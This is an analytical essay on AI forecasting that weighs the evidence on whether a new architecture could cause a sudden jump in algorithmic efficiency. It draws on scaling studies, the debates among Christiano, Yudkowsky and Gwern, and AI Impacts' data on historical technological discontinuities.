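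Both systems combined the transformer with pretraining. Developers first trained the model on a large body of ordinary text, then adapted it to each task with a much smaller set of labeled examples. OpenAI tested the effects of the transformer and pretraining separately. Its full system averaged 74.7 across a set of tasks. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM, with the same pretraining, lowered the average by 5.6 points, while keeping the transformer but skipping the pretraining lowered it by 14.8.

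So pretraining mattered more than twice as much as the architecture, at least at that size. Pretraining also worked without the transformer. Earlier in 2018, a system called ELMo had set several records with pretrained LSTMs. BERT improved on GPT-1 using the same family of network. A version the same size as GPT-1 scored 4.5 points higher on GLUE tasks, mainly because Google had trained it to use the words on both sides of a gap instead of only those before it.

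The transformer probably contributed indirectly to the 2018 leap, because pretraining helps more with larger models and more text, and transformers reduced the compute needed for both. But pretraining was a separate invention, so the leap does not measure the effect of the new architecture alone.

### A statistical estimate

Ho and colleagues pooled three benchmarks to try to avoid the peculiarities of any single one. They collected published scores on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, and found 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with enough information to use. They then fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the size of its training set and its publication date, which stands in for algorithms. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to better methods.

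On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. The well-known 22,000-fold gain comes from extending roughly that rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large, or even a 10,000-fold gain, in their data.

To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was 5.4 percent. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, achieving the same reduction without the transformer would take 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 23 percent of all the algorithmic progress they estimate, or nearly two years of it. Their earlier version, from March 2024, gave a factor of 7.2 and a share of about 20 percent.

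The 23 percent is far below the 72 percent that Gundlach and colleagues assign to the same transition, but the two calculations make different assumptions. If the transformer cuts loss by a fixed percentage, its advantage hardly grows with compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that advantage at 8.4-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 9.6-fold at 10^25. They also tried equations in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out scores almost as well, so the benchmark data can't settle which description is right.

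They also tested whether the pace of progress changed by comparing the halving time before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but for the other cutoffs the difference was usually marginal. They do not regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and they note that the test could easily miss a weaker one. Data from before 2017 are sparse. The LSTM tuning of summer 2017 may also account for some of the difference, since it improved results on two of the three benchmarks.

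Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic problem. The equation treats algorithm quality as a function of the date, as though every lab had equally good methods in a given year. But some labs are ahead, and labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let a lab use less data, the equation overestimates algorithmic progress.

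Whitfill does not know which effect dominates. In his simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year could be estimated as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the correlation. One piece of evidence suggests overestimation. In controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent for the effect of more data is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, the true rate might be about one-ninth of the estimate.

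Whitfill calls that a first pass, and it is hard to believe as an estimate for all algorithmic progress. A ninefold lower rate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain over nine years to a threefold one. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger difference, 7.9-fold, between an LSTM and a modern transformer at a tiny scale, without relying on a historical trend. Still, the criticism is a good reason to prefer experiments to curve fitting when the two disagree.

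### Why a large gain left a small mark

The transformer's tenfold gain in compute efficiency is not obvious on a chart because compute was growing so fast at the time. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. Multiplying that by their 22,000-fold algorithmic gain makes effective compute 22 billion times larger, a doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, a 9.6-fold gain equals about ten months of growth. On a chart of performance against time, the transformer would then appear as a step of less than a year, which is smaller than the existing scatter in scores.

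Growing budgets also make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the transformer. Using their equation, Ho and colleagues attribute 83 percent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and Baevski and Auli's 2018 transformer to the larger number of parameters, and only 18 percent to more efficient use of data. They acknowledge that this split may understate the transformer's contribution if its main benefit was to make larger models worth building.

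The standard benchmarks were too small to show the transformer's strength, which is making use of large amounts of data and compute. Merity and colleagues trained the AWD-LSTM for 750 passes through the same 923,000 words. With so little text, a network soon has more than enough capacity to memorize it, and the best score goes to whoever is most skilled at preventing that.

The first transformers were also small. If the advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' slopes imply, the models of 2017 had only a small part of it. The rest came as developers gradually raised their spending, so it looked like ordinary progress.

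Finally, adoption was staggered. Transformers first set records in translation in 2017, on WikiText-103 and GLUE in 2018, and on Penn Treebank only in 2019, with GPT-2. Any index that averages across benchmarks therefore shows these separate jumps as a nearly steady rise.

The smooth benchmark record is therefore weaker evidence against a future jump than it first appears. Two of the reasons it was smooth, small early models and small benchmarks, apply less to a new architecture today, because developers could test it at large scale within months. Rapid growth in compute would hide a jump only while that growth continued.

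### A world without transformers

A smooth trend might also have continued only because the transformer arrived. Gwern argued this to Christiano in 2021, saying that one basically never saw an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because LSTMs scaled poorly. As evidence, he cited Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, in which LSTMs fall behind transformers as they grow, and Droppo and Elibol's scaling exponents for speech models.

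Gwern then argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have put $10 million into a recurrent GPT-3, seen it fail, and stopped. Other companies would have had no GPT-3 to copy, and language modeling would have become a mature technology in which people waited for new ideas or much cheaper compute. He doesn't consider this speculation, because anyone can see that no great recurrent network appeared to keep the trend line straight.

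Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, because it depends on what all the other researchers would have done. Researchers commonly used attention with LSTMs by 2017, so he asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where nobody had invented attention in 2014, or one where everyone used it but never thought to apply it within a single text. He found the versions with drastic consequences implausible.

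He also thought the measured effect of moving from LSTMs to transformers was not that big. He would have been surprised by an invention that took a method from not scaling at all to scaling, but he did not think the transformer was one. This is in slight tension with his concession about translation, but the two are compatible if a gain of 10 to 100 times is large for a single idea and small next to the growth in compute over the following years, as Ho and colleagues' estimate roughly implies.

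*Attention Is All You Need* supports Christiano's view of the state of the field. It lists three earlier designs, including ConvS2S, that used convolutions to process all positions of a text in parallel. Other researchers had already applied attention within a single text for reading comprehension and summarization, though usually alongside a recurrent network. So both of the transformer's main ideas were already in use, and ConvS2S was less than a point behind the best single model in either language. The table also contradicts Gwern's ceiling, if taken literally, because the LSTM with a mixture of experts had billions of parameters, although it used only a small fraction of them on each word.

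Later scaling experiments partly support Gwern. With compute doubling every six months, the 352-fold gap that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2023 would take more than four years to close. Investors probably would not have kept funding those doublings while the results lagged so far behind. The calculation also leaves out the LSTM's other handicap, that it can't process a training text in parallel.

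Although their slope was flatter, the LSTMs in the experiment kept improving as they grew. However, none came close to the size at which Gwern expected trouble.

In *ParaRNN*, Apple researchers Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) later trained adapted versions of the LSTM and a related design, the GRU, with 7 billion parameters, 70 times Gwern's limit. The models reached perplexities comparable to those of transformers of similar size.

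Danieli and colleagues removed the obstacle of sequential training, in which a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row. They write these steps as 1,000 equations and solve them together. They start by guessing the state of the memory at every step, replace the equations with linear approximations around that guess, solve the approximations, and repeat with the improved guess. Many processors can share the work of solving a linear chain, which cuts 1,000 consecutive steps to about ten. Three rounds of guessing were enough in all their cases, and training ran up to 665 times faster than the step-by-step version. To limit the computation, they simplified how the parts of the memory influence one another, so their models differ somewhat from the LSTMs of 2017.

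In experiments with xLSTM, Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM for a given amount of compute has more parameters than the best transformer, because its recurrent operation takes less compute than attention. When loss is plotted against model size, both kinds of model fall close to a single line.

These results weaken Gwern's claim that recurrent networks had reached a dead end, but they came eight years after the transformer, and their designers could draw on what the field had learned from scaling transformers. The method for splitting up a linear chain dates from the 1980s, yet nobody trained a large LSTM this way until 2025. Perhaps the idea was hard to think of, or perhaps hardly anyone needed it once transformers worked, so the absence of large LSTMs after 2017 is poor evidence for either side.

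A delay seems more likely than a permanent plateau, because many groups were already trying to make training parallel. But a delay could have made the eventual jump larger. If general computing budgets had kept doubling every six months, a substitute that arrived three years late would have had 64 times as much compute available.

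## Why new designs usually start out weak

Earlier models already contained the transformer's main ideas and scored almost as well. On the gradual view, most important inventions arrive this way. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build it first, so the full version will replace something nearly as good.

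Christiano was writing about AI as a whole, but his argument also applies to a single architecture. Suppose an undiscovered design could cut training compute a hundredfold. A version that lacks half the necessary tricks might cut it threefold. That would be enough for a lab to adopt the design and for rivals to start improving it, so the hundredfold gain would come in steps.

This depends on the crude version being worth having. Christiano allows for exceptions, such as a project whose fixed cost is a noticeable share of a country's output, so nobody can try a small version first. He thinks these are rare.

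### A new lineage at the old level

The next architecture may owe little to the transformer, but performance can still improve without a jump, because people switch to a new technology as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. Suppose an old design scores 100 on some measure and improves by 10 percent a year, while a new one scores 10 and improves by 50 percent a year. The new design catches up after about seven and a half years, when both score around 200. A graph of the best available score gets steeper at that point but has no step.

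Ocean travel roughly followed this pattern. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Crossing speed took about 300 years to double under sail, then doubled in about 50 years under steam.

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks first versions are almost always poor because their builders sacrifice everything else to the one property they need. For example, the first plane to cross the Atlantic nonstop was a First World War bomber, and its crew crash-landed it in Ireland. His clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project needed a usable bomb quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa offers his four patterns tentatively, and thinks there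 is about a 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

A poor first version can still be far ahead of trend on one measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message and failed within weeks. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. But for a 140-character message, the cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in delivery time. Historical data is therefore needed to judge whether weak beginnings prevent jumps.

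### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts collected such data by looking for technologies that seemed to have made a jump. Its researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered bounties. They compiled 21 case studies and 38 trends. Because they picked likely candidates, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general make jumps.

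*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends. Twenty of them contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve contained a jump equal to more than a century of progress that was also clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events produced these larger jumps, and the paper describes the circumstances of each.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Circumstances |
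|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First of five record pyramids in about a century |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | Crossing speed | 351 | Planes gained enough range |
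| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | Busy crossing, new theory of bridge design |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten Parisians |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending, critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Such range requires great speed |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New family of materials |

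The last case is the closest to a new architecture. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For decades, researchers had raised the record temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 it rose by roughly 58 kelvin, to over 90, which put it about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. The record then kept rising at 5.7 kelvin a year.

This material did have a weaker forerunner, the first member of the same family, which researchers had found in 1986. Its limit was around 30 kelvin, close to the maximum that the accepted theory was thought to allow. That put it 26 years ahead of trend, a much less striking jump than the later material made. The weaker version came first, as Christiano would predict, but only by a year. A forerunner makes progress gradual only if it appears early enough for people to develop it before the stronger version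 arrives.

The 1919 Atlantic flight shows how steady improvement can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly some 1,600 miles. The plane that set the record in 1919 was about four times as fast as the best liner. Long-range missiles caused another jump in the same way, and Grace points out that anyone following the trend in rocket speed could have predicted it.

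In several other cases the cause was mainly money or will. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Korzekwa leaves many of the record ships and buildings out of his list of technological advances because they seem to have happened mainly when someone had the means and desire to build something enormous. A developer that suddenly multiplied its training budget could produce a similar jump with its existing architecture. Of the ten events, perhaps only the bridge, the bomb and the superconductor depended heavily on a new idea, and the bomb also needed the money.

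Jumps were also concentrated in measures that few people were trying hard to improve. AI Impacts found that 16 trends for secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six other trends, which tracked how well a product did its main job, averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps exceeded a century of progress. That favors the gradual view, since thousands of researchers work on the main measures of AI performance. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace leaves open whether more effort makes progress smoother.

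### Many small ideas

In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman argued from this history that when thousands or millions of people contribute, ideas don't vary so much in importance that the law of large numbers fails as a first approximation. He said this held for past computer science too. If each of 100 independent gains typically varies by as much as its average size, their total varies by only about 10 percent. With 10,000 gains, it varies by about 1 percent.

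In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants reduced the training time 15-fold through 21 separate innovations, which changed almost every part of the system. On average, each innovation made training about 14 percent faster.

Shulman already expects an intelligence explosion, but he objects to assuming that a giant algorithmic leap, without weaker predecessors, will happen at exactly the same time. He called that a "separate, additional miracle", so a forecast that includes it must have a lower probability. He granted that milestones are more likely to be reached when research is unusually easy, as it was during the move to training neural networks on graphics chips around the time of AlexNet. But he thought most milestones would be reached at other times, and that an algorithmic change without precedent in computer science was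 an unlikely cause.

The averaging works only if no single idea matters far more than the rest. A hundredfold gain equals about 463 compounded gains of 1 percent, so one such idea would outweigh years of ordinary work. The two estimates of the transformer's share of past efficiency gains, nearly three-quarters and under a quarter, differ on whether one idea dominated. Shulman's premise fits the lower estimate much better.

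### Ship sizes and the Wright Flyer

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked in the same discussion what any of this had to do with AI. There might be an algorithm, unlike current ones, that can do scientific reasoning as well as a person without much compute. Whether it exists is a fact about computation, and Bensinger saw no reason why a universe that contains such an algorithm should also have more sudden changes in the size of ships or the length of bridges.

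He suggested one possible connection, that history shows how tractable the world is, meaning how often people can understand a problem well enough to make an enormous gain. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed, and added that history shows how competitive innovation is. Both are reasons to think we can learn something from the history of ships, though not necessarily much.

Yudkowsky endorsed Bensinger's objection and went further. He compared the method to surveying how high various species fly, early in the human lineage, to calculate the odds that one of them will leave the atmosphere. His preferred example was the Wright brothers' plane of 1903, which flew when earlier machines had not. In his debate with Christiano over *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky conceded that the brothers had built prototypes, but said these were not planes that flew 80 percent slower.

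Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's argument confuses having most of the technology with having most of the effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, but they have far less than 10 percent of humanity's impact. Similarly, no one with all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin launched a currency a year earlier that handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the kind of usefulness that AI developers want, so there was no selection pressure to produce useful intermediate stages.

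Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, defended the survey. She said AI Impacts was asking how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology that people are already putting a lot of resources into. That question doesn't require bridges to resemble AI in any other way. She also pointed out that nobody was using the survey to predict how much advanced AI will eventually change the world. Christiano agrees that it will change the world a great deal.

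Discussing the Wright Flyer, Cotra said that Christiano expects smooth progress in measures many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travel per mile, but not in measures like height flown. Christiano would have predicted a long lag and much investment between the first flight and a large effect on travel. He thinks AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, and that its effect was not huge at first.

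Grace's figures support Cotra's claim about 1903. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But by 1919 its successors were 351 years ahead, in a contest that shipping companies had taken seriously for decades. A large jump can follow an unimpressive first working example of a technology when a later model passes some threshold.

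### Trends drawn afterward

Yudkowsky also complains that people find the smooth trend only after the event. A historian can now fit planes into a long story about travel, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone in 1902 could have used that story to predict the first flight. Christiano predicted how the two of them would argue about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's later Go program. He would say that it was not really above the deep learning trend traced backward, and Yudkowsky would reply that nobody had been measuring that trend. Christiano would then answer that this was because, until about two years earlier, the method had been worse than ordinary Go programs.

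AI Impacts partly guards against hindsight by extrapolating each trend only from earlier data, but it still has to choose the shape of the curve. Ten trends looked linear to the researchers at some points and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have a jump. Some of the recorded jumps may therefore reflect uncertainty about the curve more than a sudden advance.

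Predictions made in advance would avoid the problem, but the two sides struggled to find any they disagreed about. Cotra proposed choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would jump above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky was wary because he also expects measurable trends to continue in the short run, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks. He expects the benchmarks to become worse measures of real ability, and he expects results to jump above trend occasionally, when someone invents an algorithm as important as the transformer.

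Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to testing their views with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth in world output of 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky thought a proof before large AI-driven growth would fit his picture of the future better than Christiano's. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the AI model Claude, in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. World output was still growing at about 3 percent a year.

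That result slightly favors Yudkowsky. He gave a 40 to 65 percent probability to a proof before the end of the world, at most about twice Christiano's figure for a slightly different event. Christiano said later in the discussion that an early proof would not surprise him greatly, and that sudden jumps in performance would be better evidence. A famous proof can come from steady improvement as well as from a new architecture.

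### What a base rate can settle

The base rate of jumps in AI Impacts' data depends on how one counts. The average trend had a large, clear jump in about 0.1 percent of years, which would imply about a 1 percent chance per decade. But such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. The 14 percent figure is more useful for AI because it approximates the chance that a given level of performance, such as human-level ability, is first reached during a jump. Measured on a logarithmic scale, AI Impacts' figure is 16 percent, and Christiano guesses that big jumps account for about 10 percent of progress on problems people care about.

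Fourteen percent is still probably too high for technology in general, because of bias in how AI Impacts chose its cases. Another forecaster tried to avoid that bias by taking a roughly random list of 50 technologies, and judged from their histories that 12 had plausibly made a big jump. But that count includes jumps at any time in a technology's history, and a jump just as AI reaches human level is a much narrower event.

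The size of the jumps is a more serious mismatch. At the 16-month doubling time, a century of progress in AI algorithms would be a gain of about 4 × 10^22 times, which no plausible architecture could deliver. A sudden gain worth three or five years of progress could matter enormously in AI, but AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, so its study provides no base rate for the jumps most likely to occur.

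A base rate can still show how strong the case for a particular jump has to be. Someone who starts at 14 percent and then finds evidence three times as likely if the jump is coming than if it isn't should move to about 33 percent. Bensinger is right that good evidence about AI itself could outweigh any number of historical examples involving ships. AI Impacts agrees in principle. It says it would take the idea of a single decisive algorithm seriously given strong reason to think that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps, but it had not found strong reason to think either.

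Christiano gives fast takeoff about a 30 percent chance, which is higher than his estimate for big jumps, but by fast takeoff he means that world output will double in one year without first having doubled over four years. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that this could happen even if the technology improves gradually, because AI might have little effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. The 30 percent therefore includes futures in which no architecture breaks the trend. Christiano also said in 2021 that if transformative AI came within ten years, he would expect a very fast takeoff, perhaps lasting about a year, because weaker systems would not have had time to change the world first.

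## Whether competition has already found the best architectures

Nobody has replaced the transformer in nine years, although doing so would be very profitable. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, by the blogger Philipp Dubach (2026), cites reporting that OpenAI spent at least $500 million on each major training run of the model it released as GPT-4.5. A design that needed a third of the compute would have saved more than $300 million per run.

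Several large companies and thousands of academics are looking for such a design. They begin with ideas that are easy to think of and cheap to test. After nine years they have presumably found most of the easy ones, so any remaining improvements are either small or hard to find.

That conclusion still leaves room for a jump, because an idea that is hard to find can also bring a very large gain. Ruling out a jump would require showing that researchers in competitive fields tend to find the large gains early. Christiano believes something close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his 2018 thought experiment, in which 20 good graduate students from 1990 are given a big budget and the computers, data and software tools of 2017. Christiano thought they could plausibly get close to the best machine learning results of 2017 in about three years. If so, researchers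 approach the limit of what their hardware and data allow fairly quickly, and a much better method rarely goes unnoticed for long.

### Controlled tests of new designs

Researchers constantly publish improvements to the transformer, but few help when compared fairly with the original. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published modifications in a single Google codebase. They compared each one with a standard 223-million-parameter transformer, usually keeping either the parameter count or the amount of computation about the same. Most made no meaningful difference.

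They made a special effort with the Universal Transformer, which passes a text through the same block of layers repeatedly. Early in training, its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. They tried 25 other configurations, but only two did better than 2.40, and the best reached 2.27.

The changes that worked were mostly minor. The baseline model had a final loss of 1.838. An activation function called SwiGLU lowered this to 1.789, and a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside the network, tested separately, lowered it to 1.821. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design with five times the parameters but about the same computation, reached 1.758. All of these ideas later became common in leading models, so the field seems to adopt improvements once someone has shown they work.

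Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 modifications that Narang and colleagues had not covered, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They scored every version on 12 benchmarks and trained the unmodified transformer three times to measure how much its scores varied by chance. Six modifications appeared to help, seven made no clear difference and six did harm. Testing 19 ideas will probably produce a few improvements by chance, and only two remained after a correction for this. The larger one raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. The other broke down during training in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

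The larger models also provided weak evidence in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline. Their average advantage rose from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and the best of them had ranked only seventh at the smaller size. Some of these gains may grow with scale, but the team trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven modifications look better.

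Apart from the extra work on the Universal Transformer, neither team tuned the training settings for each design. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without such tuning. That seems reasonable for small changes, but it may be unfair to bigger ones. Chen and colleagues, for instance, found a modification whose steeper scaling line disappeared when it was trained with the standard transformer's settings. Some of the designs that failed at Tencent were also meant for much larger models. One of them, HyperConnections, adds extra channels between layers. Its inventors had reported a benefit at a far larger scale, and the Tencent codebase could run only a partial version.

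These experiments are good evidence that further small changes to the transformer would improve it little at these sizes. They are much weaker evidence about whether replacing it would help. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out designs that do away with ordinary attention.

### How much better design has contributed

In September 2026, researchers published an experiment that separated progress in models from progress in data. They collected language model recipes and training datasets made public from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer and the training settings. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

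Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, while switching datasets between the same years cut it by a factor of 12. The gain from the recipe is 24 percent a year. Over the six years, that adds up to about two and a half years of algorithmic progress at the 16-month doubling time. Both recipes use transformers, so this figure excludes the gain from inventing the transformer.

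The exact split is uncertain. Multiplying 3.7 by 12 gives about 44, but when the researchers compared the oldest pair directly with the newest, they measured a gain of 57 percent a year, or only about 15-fold over the period. They could do only limited tuning of each recipe, and they expect that different improvements would have helped on harder benchmarks, such as coding.

Scale is the more serious limitation. The researchers suspect that better models helped mainly by making huge training runs possible. Large runs can become unstable, run out of memory, or be slowed by communication between chips. Many inventions since 2019 address these problems, but an experiment at 10^19 FLOP captures almost none of their benefit. The benefit of better data might also shrink in large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text without much harm.

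Byrnes reached a similar rate by estimating the gains from individual inventions. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and the choice of good training settings. In his rough accounting, mixture-of-experts designs contributed perhaps a factor of 3, five changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined together contributed less than 1.5, and everything else contributed about 2. Byrnes says he is not remotely an expert on the subject. He first put the total between 3 and 5, and raised it after readers criticized that version.

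Byrnes checked the estimate against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes can explain this with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to match the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible.

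Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a far higher figure in 2025, guessing that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He said that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2, some around 2, and occasionally one of about 10. Fourfold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000-fold over that period, and does not believe that figure.

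They may be counting different things. Amodei's figure includes running models more efficiently on their hardware, and Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the bigger cluster runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed instead of 60. If its engineers get it back to 60, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although it has only restored its earlier efficiency on chips that already count as extra compute. One of Byrnes's readers also pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate. For 2020 he cited only 1.68-fold a year, or a doubling every 16 months.

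Another reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of techniques, and listed more than a dozen others from recent Chinese models. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, may double efficiency by itself. A member of the team replied that their paper covers inventions only up to mid-2023.

Amodei's occasional tenfold multipliers matter more to the question of a jump than any average does. If companies really find one every few years, large gains have not run out. But Amodei doesn't identify them in the passage, and a tenfold gain from using chips better would not be evidence about architecture.

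### Gains that small experiments miss

A field that tests its ideas in small experiments can miss improvements that appear only at larger scales. Suppose the two designs in the earlier example, with scaling exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, had curves that crossed at 10^19 FLOP instead of 10^14. A researcher who tried the new design with around 10^18 FLOP would find that it needs 1.6 times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it. Yet the new design would be four times as efficient at 10^22 FLOP and ten times as efficient at 10^24.

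Competing developers find the architectural gains that show up in inexpensive experiments. Any large gains that remain are therefore more likely than average to come from architectures that perform poorly at small scale, which are also the ones most capable of producing a jump.

How hard such a design is to find depends on where the curves cross. A test at 10^22 FLOP would take a hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a little over a day. Many labs can afford that, though they would need some reason to scale up a design that has been losing. But if the curves crossed at 10^22 FLOP, the fourfold gain would appear only at 10^25, the scale of a modern training run, and hardly anyone would spend that much on a design that had lost every smaller test.

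*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single chip of the kind just described could perform in half a day. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost none, because they perform the same calculation faster and can be checked without training a whole model.

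The compute used in experiments on the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

Both sides can use these numbers. Testing an idea as important as the transformer once took very little compute, so if another existed that was just as easy to recognize, any of thousands of people could have found it by now. The rise in compute may be a sign that ideas testable with little compute are running out, though researchers might also be using more simply because they have it. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests at scale. He warns that testing at scale may often take much more compute than the original research.

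### The advantage of fitting existing hardware

A good design can also lose because the chips and software of the day don't suit it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the available tools, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives. Hooker warns that specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to explore unusual ideas.

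The penalty for using chips inefficiently can be large. One of Byrnes's readers collected figures for large transformer training runs, which used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' theoretical speed. A new design that reached only 10 percent would need a fourfold gain in compute efficiency to match the training cost of a transformer that reached 40 percent. Anyone who compared the two by cost would then conclude that the new design had no advantage.

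Several of the modifications that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests originally came from the codebase the team used to run them. The researchers concluded that a gain may depend heavily on implementation details. They did ask the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the hardware lottery may have held back text diffusion. A diffusion model starts with a masked or scrambled passage and refines many tokens at once, whereas a standard language model writes one at a time. Developers have pursued the idea despite the transformer's head start. Dubach reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matches a Llama model of the same size, and that Google's Gemini Diffusion has produced 1,479 tokens per second.

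The hardware lottery makes it more plausible that a better design has been overlooked. It also makes a sudden jump from that design harder, because its developers would first have to write efficient software for it and perhaps wait for new chips, which would give rivals time to notice.

### AI systems that search for designs

AI systems have begun to take over some of this work. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. According to Dubach, it sped up one calculation used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The speedup was for an existing architecture, but the same ability could reduce the work of writing efficient code for an unfamiliar one.

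Karpathy's AutoResearch, released in March 2026, gives an AI agent more freedom. The agent edits the training code, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if it helps and tries again. Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully, but the agent still found about 20 improvements that also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11 percent.

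*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that language models improve a design quickly at first and then stall. They can propose many different architectures, but each proposal is close to an independent guess, so they don't systematically test how several choices interact. The researchers had a model divide its design into interchangeable parts, then had a conventional search program try combinations of them. The result was better than what the language model had reached before it stalled.

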